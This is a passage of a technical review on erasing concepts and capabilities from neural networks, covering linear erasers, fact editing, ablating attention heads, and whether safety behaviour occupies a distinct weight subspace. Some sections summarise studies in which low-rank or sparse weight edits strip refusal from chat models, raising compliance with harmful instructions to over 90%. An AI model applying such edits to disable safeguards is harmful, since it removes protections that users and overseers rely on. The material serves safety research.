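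Erasing a concept that a model uses everywhere damages its predictions much more, even if the concept occupies few dimensions. One experiment applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The edit was refitted at each layer because earlier edits change later activations. LLaMA-7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 0.69. Pythia-6.9B's error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.66).

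The guarantee has two limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank two groups when its averages for them are equal. If one group scores 0, 0, 0 and the other 1, 1, −2, both average zero, but the second group scores higher in two thirds of cross-group pairs. The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the edit, and the averages may differ slightly on new data.

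Nonlinear probes are a bigger problem. If one group's activations are all at −1 or 1 and the other's are all at −3 or 3, the averages match, but squaring the numbers separates the groups perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary separates two groups after LEACE. Such nonlinear traces seem to be common in real activations. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger trained small neural networks that predicted gender from BERT's activations after LEACE with 98.6% accuracy. They then deleted more dimensions, chosen to make the two groups' whole distributions match.

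| Edit | Dimensions left | Gender accuracy, nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE, then further deletion | 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| LEACE, then further deletion | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE, then further deletion | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Random guessing | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Removing one dimension was enough to defeat linear probes, but bringing a nonlinear probe close to chance took more than 600 of the 768, though a better search might need fewer. A nonlinear edit can also preserve more of the other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) retained about 74% profession accuracy with gender accuracy at about 56%. Its guarantee assumes that the erased concept is independent of everything worth keeping. Gender and profession are not independent,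 so no method can completely erase one and preserve all of the other.

How much information survives erasure depends on the concept. *MANCE* (2026) applies LEACE and then equalises the groups' covariances. Afterwards, a nonlinear probe could not detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but it still scored 14.8 percentage points above the floor for gender and 11.5 above it for safety. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe could still identify patients' sex almost perfectly after LEACE was applied to a chest X-ray model. This may be partly because the experimenters fitted LEACE on individual records but ran the probe on averages for each patient.

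Transformer layers are also nonlinear, so a later layer might use information that a linear probe cannot detect. For hazardous knowledge, it is unclear what the labels would be. One could label text by whether it is about virology and erase that distinction. This would make it harder for the model to recognize virology text, but the procedure has no step that deletes facts about viruses.

### Rewriting one fact

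Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 to change individual facts in a model's weights. It treats a matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, identifies a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the output Wk, the value, carries what the model associates with it. To change a fact, ROME picks a new value v* for the key k* and sets

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

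where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The added piece has rank one. C plays much the same role as Σ in LEACE, steering the edit away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily.

Suppose C is the identity matrix, k* = (1, 0), the old value is (2, 1) and the new value is (0, 3). The edit adds (−2, 2) times the key's first entry to every output. The output for the key (0, 1) doesn't change, while the output for (0.5, 0.5) shifts by (−1, 1). The edit therefore also changes the outputs for subjects whose keys are similar to the target's. To delete a fact rather than replace it, one would choose a new value that leads to no particular answer. Deleting 1,000 unrelated facts would take about 1,000 such edits, and their sum could have rank 1,000.

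Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. They corrupted the subject in the model's input, restored the original activations one place at a time, and noted which restorations brought back the right answer. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results did not predict where edits would work. In 2025, Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unlearning.

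An edit in the wrong place can change a model's answer without removing the original fact. Suppose layer 6 supplies the answer "Paris". An edit to layer 10 can add enough support for "Rome" to outweigh it, so the model answers "Rome" while layer 6 still supplies "Paris". Such an edit can pass a test of the model's answers. That may be good enough for correcting an outdated fact, but if the goal is to remove a dangerous fact, the fact is still in the weights.

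Testing whether an edit changes the right weights requires knowing which weights store the knowledge, and using a localisation method to find them would be circular. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this circularity in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with a separate set of weights for each group. Training on ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set.

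The researchers then ran several unlearning methods and scored each weight by the size and direction of the change each method made to it. They measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups' share scores higher than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model and corrects for text length, was the best of the existing methods at making the smaller model forget email addresses, but its precision was only 0.515. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME designed to leave the outputs for other facts unchanged, caused less forgetting and was no more precise. A version of Gradient Difference that could change only the correct weights had a precision of 0.915. It caused about as much forgetting as SimNPO and did less damage to general performance.

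Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the addresses would resurface by training the models to answer questions about other people, then prompting them up to 200 times for the forgotten addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, another method that first locates the relevant parts of the model, leaked a large share of the addresses. SimNPO leaked some, and the version with access to the correct weights leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as that version did, despite its poor precision.

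These results suggest that a removal lasts if it targets the right weights, at least for some data. They don't show that a low-rank edit would target those weights. A random 5% of the entries in a large matrix will almost always form a matrix of full rank, so the planted facts span many directions despite occupying few weights. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be confined to a small set of weights. If it isn't, even knowing exactly where it is stored might not allow a clean removal.

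### Rank-2 adapters that equalise answers

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, skip the search for a location and let training find the edit. They attach a rank-2 LoRA adapter to each attention and feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.2-1B, about 1.4 million trainable values in all. The input is a set of prompts, each with a right answer y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻. For "What do bees make?", these are "honey" and "milk". Training minimises the gap

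L_target = log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)

together with three penalties:

L = L_target + λ₁L_text + λ₂L_norm + λ₃L_sparse

L_text is the average squared size of the adapters' outputs on general text, so it limits their effect on that text. L_norm is the average squared size of the adapters' weights, which keeps them from growing too large. L_sparse is the average absolute size of those weights, which pushes many of them towards zero and concentrates the edit in fewer places. In a test on translation, dropping any one of the three made the removal slightly weaker and harmed other abilities more.

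Fu and colleagues built 24 tasks with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and removed each capability separately. The last column below is the model's average score when it wrote its own answers to about 50 further questions from each task.

| Capability removed | Accuracy on it | Perplexity (11.1 before) | Score across tasks (0.497 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.1 | 0.516 |
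| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.2 | 0.480 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% → 51.5% | 11.3 | 0.460 |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| World knowledge | 76.3% → 65.8% | 12.4 | 0.454 |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.6 | 0.415 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% → 75.0% | 11.0 | 0.519 |
| Average of all 24 | 67.5% → 41.6% | 13.9 | 0.472 |

The method worked best on narrow tasks. Trying to remove language generation, which draws on most of what the model does, more than quadrupled perplexity and still left accuracy at 77.8%. Accuracy on world knowledge, the task closest to the facts in WMDP, fell by only about ten points. Results for individual tasks are noisy because each test set had only about 20 to 40 questions.

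The score of zero on mathematics is better evidence that the knowledge is still there than that it was removed. Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct when the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong one. A model that had lost the ability would get about half of these right by chance. To get every one wrong, it must still tell the answers apart. The loss allows this because it keeps falling after the two probabilities are equal. It is log 7, or 1.95, when the right answer has probability 0.7 and the wrong one 0.1. It is 0 when both have probability 0.3, and −1.95 when the right answer has 0.1 and the wrong one 0.7. In one example about who received a gift, the right answer's lead went from 0.312 to −0.224. The score across tasks also casts doubt on the removal, because it rose slightly after the edit even though it appears to include mathematics questions.

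Even exact equality between two answers would show only that the model no longer prefers one to the other. After the edit, the lead of "Sonne" over "Mond" as the German for "sun" fell from 0.923 to 0.000. Both words might now be equally plausible outputs, or the model might give almost no probability to either and output something else. Fu and colleagues did not fine-tune the edited models to see how quickly the abilities returned, although another adapter of the same rank could undo the edit.

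They also take the success of rank 2 as evidence that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces. Rank 2 lowered common-sense accuracy by 21 points, while ranks 1, 4 and 8 lowered it by 3. But a rank-8 adapter can represent any change that a rank-2 adapter can, so its weaker result must come from how it was trained. If the scaling constant α stayed at 16, for example, the factor α/r would have fallen from 8 at rank 2 to 2 at rank 8. The lowest rank of edit that switches an ability off is also weak evidence of how many dimensions the ability occupies, as with the rank-1 adapters that trigger misbehaviour.

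The experiments suggest where different skills are easiest to disrupt. Fu and colleagues trained adapters on BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests that pair correct sentences with incorrect ones, and measured the size of the change at each layer. The changes were largest in early layers for word forms and in later layers for sentence structure, while changes for meaning were spread across all layers. They do not report how far accuracy fell on these tests, so the results don't show how well the adapters removed each skill.

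### Switching off attention heads

Each attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, and setting a head's output to zero switches it off. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads in each 4,096-wide layer, switching off one head is the same as removing a component of rank at most 128 from the layer's output matrix. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off five heads could lower a model's score on the target task by up to 60 percentage points.

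The model has 1,024 heads. To pick five by testing every head and repeating the search after each choice would take 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead switch off many heads at once, in M different combinations, and record the accuracy each time. If only two heads matter and each is worth 20 points, accuracy falls by 0, 20 or 40 points depending on which of them a combination includes, and few pairs of heads will fit the whole pattern. They find the heads by minimising

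(1/2M)‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ·Σ|x_j|

where y holds the M accuracies, β₀ is the baseline accuracy, Φ records which heads were off in each test, and x_j is the estimated effect of switching off head j. The last term pushes most of the effects to zero. This technique, compressed sensing, needed only 100 to 200 evaluations for most tasks. It assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, so it would struggle with an ability that has spare copies.

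Switching off the five heads lowered GSM8K scores by 40.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 60.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, while both models lost about one point on general tests. The heads also affected scores on other tests of the same skill. For example, switching off the heads found with GSM8K lowered Llama's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Losses on code writing ranged from 6.9 points in one Llama model to 49.0 in a Qwen model.

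Two heads accounted for 35 of the points that Llama lost on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without them, the model may be unable to fetch the numbers, even if the rest of its arithmetic is intact. Bair and colleagues support this reading. They describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient, because models did poorly when they kept the task's heads but lost most of the others.

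Hazardous knowledge was much harder to isolate. On WMDP, no search method found heads in Llama-3.1-8B that caused a large drop. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head lowered WMDP scores to about 25%, the level of guessing, and left three general language tests unaffected. But it also lowered MMLU scores to chance, which a developer who ran only those three tests would miss. MMLU questions have the same format as WMDP questions, and the head seems to help with answering multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject.

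Some heads support almost all of a model's abilities. Switching off one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on general tests, and the model often repeated itself. Bair and colleagues excluded such heads from their task-specific results. They aimed to locate abilities rather than remove them permanently, and they do not report trying to retrain the damaged models.

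### Changing one number

Parameter decomposition breaks weights into smaller pieces than heads. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components,

W ≈ m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with every m equal to 1 in the original model. Each component responds to input along its v and writes output along its u. Training chooses the components so that, on any given input, most of them can be turned down without changing the model's output, even when an adversary picks the combination most likely to break it. Components found this way often respond to a recognisable kind of text.

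In an exploratory experiment in 2026, a researcher applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and tried to remove its German while keeping its English. The researcher froze the components and trained only the multiplier m of one component in the last layer. Training raised the prediction error on German to that of a uniform guess over all tokens, and penalised changes to the model's predictions on English. About four tokens of German text were enough to reach that error with almost no damage to English. Rank-1 and rank-4 LoRA adapters trained with the same objective needed 32 tokens.

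The comparison unfairly favors the single-number edit, because the decomposition had already used a great deal of text, including German, to find and label the component. The edit's selectivity is more interesting. The researcher had accidentally set up training to protect only English, and the LoRA adapters usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian badly. So did an earlier edit that rescaled 16 components, most of which responded to foreign languages in general. The edit to one component spared French and Spanish but still damaged Italian, and inspection showed that the component also responds to Italian. A developer who can see what a component does has some chance of predicting such side effects, which is much harder with an ordinary adapter.

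The best solution made m negative, so the component worked against German whenever German appeared. Deleting the component would have meant setting m to zero. Schiffman's experiments on indirect objects showed that reversing a signal can destroy a behaviour that survives the signal's deletion. The model may therefore have kept most of its knowledge of German, and anyone with the edited weights could try to recover it by changing m back.

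## How much one behaviour's subspace is shared with others

An edit that removes one behaviour also weakens anything else that uses the same directions. The edit that suppressed German harmed Italian because the component it changed responds to both languages. The angles between subspaces predict this damage almost exactly in simple classifiers, but much less accurately in language models. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether there is a subspace that serves only safety, partly because they were looking for different things.

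### What a shared direction costs

Let v be the direction to remove and k a direction to keep, both unit vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 (an angle of about 53 degrees). Then k = 0.6v + 0.8w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Projecting out v leaves 0.8w, whose squared length is 0.64, so the edit removes 36% of k's squared length. If later layers use the component along k to detect the kept behaviour, that component falls from 1 to 0.64.

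Deleting one direction removes a share of another equal to the square of the cosine between them, so a small overlap removes very little. A cosine of 0.1 removes 1%. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measured the cosine in real models between a direction associated with better reasoning and one that separates refusal from compliance. After a rescaling that makes activations vary equally in every direction, the cosine averaged about 0.13 in size, so deleting one direction would remove less than 2% of the other. The cosine was consistently negative, though, so training that improves reasoning pushes the model slightly but steadily away from refusal.

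Small overlaps also add up. Deleting ten perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.2 to k, removes 10 × 0.04 = 40% of k's squared length. Ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would remove about 0.2% on average, which is why deleting random subspaces rarely does harm.

Researchers compare two subspaces using principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For two subspaces of the same dimension, the average squared cosine of these angles is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

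*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons to expect a large overlap between dangerous knowledge and related harmless knowledge. Legitimate and hazardous work in the same field use the same technical vocabulary. The early and middle layers build general concepts that both rely on, and the two diverge mainly in deeper layers. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated facts share neurons.

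### A minimum cost for every fixed eraser

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *SCOPE* how much damage an eraser must do in a setting simple enough to analyse. For example, a classifier that recognises 100 people's faces has to forget ten. The network turns each photograph into a vector z, and a final linear layer gives each person c the score w_c·z.

The classifier counts as having forgotten the ten people if no linear probe can tell them apart from one another better than chance. As with LEACE, that requires their average vectors to coincide. A linear eraser must therefore delete the whole subspace U spanned by the differences between those averages. (The proof assumes that each person's vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance.) The cost is the average squared change in the scores of the people to be kept, summed over those people. If the kept people's vectors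 have the same average squared size in every direction, the lowest possible cost is

Σ_r ‖P_U w_r‖² = Σ_i ρ_i cos²θ_i

The first sum runs over the kept people, and P_U is the projection onto U. In the second sum, the θ_i are the principal angles between U and the subspace spanned by the kept people's w_r. The weight ρ_i measures how strongly the kept scores depend on the i-th direction of that subspace.

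For projections, the proof is short. Deleting a unit direction q changes the score of person r by (w_r·q)(q·z), with a mean square of (w_r·q)². These mean squares add up over perpendicular directions, and none is negative. The eraser has to delete U, so the total is smallest when it deletes nothing else. Cai and colleagues call this minimum the entanglement frontier, and show that no other fixed linear map can achieve a lower value. It is zero only if U is perpendicular to every direction the kept scores depend on.

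For example, suppose U is the first axis and the only kept person has w = (1.2, 1.6). This vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.6 to the axis, so the minimum loss is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, the square of the deleted entry, 1.2.

The researchers tested the formula on five datasets of objects, faces and speakers' voices, using two kinds of network. The damage computed from the geometry alone closely matched the measured damage (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). Deleting random subspaces of the same dimension did far less damage, so the damage came from the choice of directions rather than their number. The directions that separated the forgotten classes lay almost entirely inside the subspace used to score the kept classes.

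*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE with SPLICE, a fixed linear eraser that removes a concept while exactly preserving the features' covariance with a task-relevant label. This is compatible with the theorem because preserving that covariance can still change an existing classifier's output. Suppose the features (x, y) vary equally in every direction, the concept lies along (1, 0), and the label's covariance with the features lies along (0.6, 0.8). The map from (x, y) to (0.75y, y) meets SPLICE's requirements because it sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But a classifier that reads the features along (0.6, 0.8) now gets 1.25y instead of 0.6x + 0.8y. The average squared change in its output is 0.56, compared with 0.36 for ordinary projection.

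So a new classifier trained on the edited features could still learn the label, but the edit would disrupt the existing classifier more than plain projection would. For a language model, the effect on the existing later layers is what matters, unless the developer retrains them after the edit.

### An eraser that depends on the input

The frontier applies only to erasers that treat every input in the same way. Cai and colleagues escape it with a gate g(z) between 0 and 1:

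M(z) = z − g(z)·P_Q z

Q is the deleted subspace, which contains U. The gate compares the highest score among the forgotten classes with the highest among the kept ones, and it is close to 1 only when a forgotten class scores higher. If the gate opened for every forgotten input and no kept one, the eraser would delete the forgotten classes without harming the kept ones. Otherwise, the harm to the kept classes is at most a constant times √α, where α is the gate's average value on kept inputs.

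In a speaker-recognition test, the classifier had to forget ten speakers. The researchers then trained a new linear classifier on the edited features. The gate raised its accuracy on the kept speakers from 80.9% to 92.4%, and it never recognised the forgotten speakers, with or without the gate. When the researchers kept the gate but deleted a random subspace of the same dimension instead, the new classifier recognised the forgotten speakers 89.4% of the time, so the forgetting depended on which subspace was deleted.

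This kind of removal is weaker than it may sound. The gate uses the original network's ability to recognise the forgotten classes and leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who holds them can skip the last step. Like refusal, the gate depends on recognising what it is meant to block.

Cai and colleagues did not test language models. The theorem would not apply directly to such models, because many nonlinear layers follow most edits. A gate would also be harder to build. A face classifier already produces a score for each person, but a language model has no ready-made score for "hazardous virology". A gate that often misclassified ordinary virology as hazardous would bring back much of the collateral damage.

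### Safety-critical ranks in Llama-2-chat

In language models, much of the debate about overlap concerns safety training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B-chat and its 13-billion-weight sibling that contribute to safety and to nothing else. They started from two sets of text, one in which the model refuses harmful instructions and one in which it answers ordinary requests. For each weight matrix W, they:

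1. recorded the inputs X that reach W while the model processes its responses, and took the singular value decomposition of the outputs WX;
2. kept the leading output directions for the refusals, with projector Π_s, and for the ordinary answers, with projector Π_u;
3. subtracted (I − Π_u)Π_s W from W.

The subtracted piece is the part of W that matters for refusals, after removing everything along the leading directions for ordinary answers. In one setting for the 7B model, the researchers used the top six refusal directions and protected the top 96 ordinary ones, so the change to each matrix had rank at most six. The model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful instructions under normal conditions, and 97% with an adversarial string of characters added. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed at 0.58. Across all the settings that worked, the change had a rank below 100 out of 4,096,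 which the paper gives as about 2.5%.

The protection in the third step was essential. When Wei and colleagues deleted only the most important refusal direction from each matrix, without protecting anything, accuracy on the six tests fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so the edited model did no better than chance. This makes sense because a refusal is also a piece of English, and the directions that matter most for writing one probably matter for writing anything.

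The paper also reports that the leading directions for refusals and for ordinary answers overlapped less in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. Components that could be used to detect harmful requests were not necessarily specific to safety. Probes on more than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but deleting the heads with the most accurate probes did more general damage, for the same loss of safety, than deleting individually chosen weights.

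*SafeSeek* (2026) reports a similar separation in a newer model. Removing a sparse set of components from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9% and largely preserved general abilities.

### Four tests that found no safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached the opposite conclusion with five Llama and Qwen models of one to seven billion weights. They examined defences that protect a model during fine-tuning by restricting changes along supposed safety directions. To find these directions, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the released, safety-trained model and took the leading singular directions of the difference. They repeated the analysis with versions they had trained only on safe responses.

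For the first test, they fine-tuned each released model on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each weight update that lay inside the candidate subspace. A subspace specific to safety should preserve the effect of harmful training much better than that of maths training. The table shows the results with a quarter of the directions kept, alongside those for a random subspace of the same size. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

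| Model | Maths, before → full update | Maths, candidate / random subspace | Harmfulness, before → full update | Harmfulness, candidate / random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |
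| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.40 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the candidate subspace amplifies useful and harmful learning alike, and that any change along its directions has a large effect. Results from the two smallest models support this well. In the other three, the candidate subspace noticeably helped harmful training but made almost no difference to maths. These three models had only 7 to 11 points to gain in maths, so a real advantage could be hard to see, and there is one in Qwen2.5-3B when three quarters of the directions are kept (0.68 against 0.65). Still, the effects on useful and harmful learning are less similar than the paper's summary suggests.

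The second test resembled a realistic attack. The researchers mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths data, fine-tuned the models, and deleted the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in maths. The targeted deletion reduced maths performance more than deleting random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

The third test compared the leading directions of the updates. The safety and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most, although one might expect them to act on the same directions because they push a model's behaviour in opposite ways. In the released models, the updates from maths and from harmful training overlapped most. In the versions trained only on safe responses, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update.

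For the last test, the researchers compared activations on maths problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations on the maths problems. The weight results also held for a model trained with a different safety method. No layer the researchers examined separated safety from general learning.

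### Why both results can be true

Wei and colleagues removed the directions that ordinary answers use before labelling any direction safety-critical, while Ponkshe and colleagues did not. When Wei and colleagues skipped that step, they found, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, that the leading "safety" direction was vital to everything else. The difference between a base model and its released version also includes what the model learned about following instructions, so the leading directions of that difference were unlikely to be specific to safety. The versions trained only on safe responses partly address this objection, but those models still had to learn to write answers.

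The experiments also tested different things. Wei and colleagues deleted part of a finished model and checked whether it still refused, while Ponkshe and colleagues restricted what a model could learn next and checked whether this reduced harmful learning more than other learning. A model's refusals may depend on a few directions even though it can learn harmful behaviour through many others. Wei and colleagues found evidence of this when they froze the weights most important to safety and fine-tuned the rest of the model on 100 harmless examples. Even with 67% of the weights frozen, the model then failed to refuse 89% of harmful instructions, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen.

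Measures of overlap can also miss a small but decisive difference. If two sets of prompts share 99 of their 100 leading directions, their overlap is at least 0.99, but the remaining direction might determine whether the model refuses. The comparison also starts from the directions with the most variance, while the refusal direction that Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3 was among those with the least. The activation test is therefore weak evidence against a small refusal subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model. They deny only that any subspace encodes safety alone and keeps doing so as the model is fine-tuned.

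*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines a related weakness, that the safety region found may depend on the dataset used, and concludes that safety is unlikely to lie in separable subspaces. It also gives a reason for some overlap, which is that a model must understand a harmful request before refusing it, and understanding is a general ability.

Of the two results, Wei and colleagues' is more relevant to removing a capability because it concerns deletion from a finished model, although they removed a tendency rather than a capability.

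### When deleting one kind of refusal changes the others

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured side effects directly in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Their main dataset has five kinds of request that models refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. They gave the models each request once with instructions to comply and once with instructions to refuse, and took the difference in activations. For each kind of request, they used the first two principal components of these differences to define a two-dimensional subspace.

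They then projected out one subspace at a time and measured the change in the margin, log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY), for every kind of request. A change of 4 in the margin changes the odds of refusing rather than complying by a factor of about 55. The table gives the average size of the change over the last 12 layers.

| Model | Effect on the target | Average effect on the others | Largest effect on another | Random subspace |
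|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

On average, deleting the subspace for one kind of request changed some other kind at least as much as the intended one. Weaker projections reduced the intended effect and the side effects together. Using more dimensions made the side effects worse. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, going from one dimension to two raised the intended effect from 2.1 to 4.3 and the average side effect from 1.2 to 3.8. A third dimension left the intended effect almost unchanged at 4.2 but raised the average side effect to 5.1.

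These results are weaker evidence about unrelated behaviours than the paper's language suggests. Sharma and colleagues call the five kinds of refusal different behaviours, but all five end in the same choice between two words, and the subspaces come from contrasts between complying and refusing, so some spillover is built into the design. The researchers also tested a second dataset, made up of real jailbreak requests. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, deleting the subspace for sexual content lowered the margin by 3.7 to 4.2 for all eight categories of request, while deleting the one for hate and harassment raised it by 0.5 to 0.9 for all eight. The effect depended far more on which subspace was deleted than on the category of request, as one would expect if each deletion mainly shifted a shared decision. The researchers found similar spillover for sycophancy across five subjects, such as history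 and mathematics, but they did not report whether deleting refusal changes sycophancy or the reverse.

The side effects were often lopsided. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected explicit and harmful ones, while the reverse deletions did little. Overlap cannot explain this, because the angle from A to B is the same as the angle from B to A. Sharma and colleagues propose that closeness to the model's decision also matters. A little algebra shows why. If the decision depends on the component of an activation h along a direction d, deleting a direction a changes that component by

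−(a·h)(a·d)

The first factor depends on overlap, and is large when the tested requests have a strong component along a. The second is large when a lies close to the decision direction d. Suppose a has a cosine of 0.9 with d, and b has a cosine of 0.1. If type-B requests have a component of 2 along a, deleting a changes their score by 1.8. If type-A requests have a component of 2 along b, deleting b changes their score by only 0.2.

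In the three smaller models, the largest side effects occurred mainly where overlap was high and the deleted subspace lay close to the decision. Part of this pattern was expected, because the researchers chose the decision directions by their correlation with the same margin they used to measure the effects. Overlap and closeness to the decision are modest predictors of side effects. The correlation between overlap and the size of side effects was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B. The larger models gave mixed results, with correlations of about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B and a different pattern in Mistral-Small-24B. In several of the larger models, subspaces further from the decision had larger side effects, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

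Low overlap also does not guarantee that removing one behaviour will leave others intact. Nadaf took the direction for a misaligned character and removed its component along the subspace that a model uses to portray a villain when asked. A substantial part of the direction remained, so it was geometrically distinct from that subspace. But deleting the remaining part weakened the model's ability to write villains at least as much as its misalignment. Later layers can combine directions that are perpendicular in earlier ones, as Wollschläger and colleagues found with refusal.

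### Predicting the damage in advance

Even a rough measure of overlap can help a developer choose where to intervene. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compares features associated with safety with those that identify the language of a text. In one layer of a Llama model, the two sets had no features in common and a cosine similarity of 0.093. Strengthening the harmlessness features in that layer cut harmful responses by 12 percentage points and rarely changed the language of the answers or made them less fluent. Across the experiments, these side effects were worse when the cosine similarity was higher.

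Image generators show a clearer pattern. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) estimates an entanglement coefficient for a concept from how much its activations overlap with those of other concepts. In the main tests, the coefficient ranged from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs, and erasing a more entangled concept did more damage to its neighbours. The coefficient also depends on the model. In SDXL, another image generator, it was 0.72 for castles and 0.65 for cats.

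The damage was also greatest for concepts close to the target. When the experimenters erased dogs, cats or castles from a third model, FLUX, the preservation score for neighbouring concepts fell to between 36 and 41, while the score for unrelated ones stayed above 95. An evaluation that covered mostly unrelated concepts would have shown almost none of this damage, and an average MMLU score can hide damage in the same way.

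*PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to make such predictions for language models before unlearning begins. It separates the intended loss from damage within the same domain and damage in distant domains. The best predictors describe how the forget set relates to the knowledge being tested, such as their closeness in meaning, shared words and the relative shapes of their representations. These predictors remained useful across unlearning algorithms, which suggests that some of the damage depends on what one tries to remove rather than on the method used.

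Capabilities seem to differ in how much of their subspace they share with others. When Fu and colleagues used rank-2 adapters to remove translation from a small Llama model, translation accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57.5%, with no loss in general text prediction. The same method lowered accuracy on language understanding only from 100% to 96.7%, but raised perplexity on general text from 11.1 to 13.6.

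### Changing the entanglement and keeping the rest fixed

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of entanglement, because dogs and castles also differ in many other ways, as do translation and language understanding. Testing whether entanglement itself causes collateral damage would require varying it while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) came close to doing this.

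They trained six language models with 254 million weights on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which about 3.7% came from biology articles. To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that steers what a model learns from chosen text into a small set of weights. One model trained normally, and the others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. More masking separated biology further from other topics on three measures, each based on the distance between their final-layer activations. The largest jump came between 40% and 60%, so the six models were closer to two groups than to an even scale.

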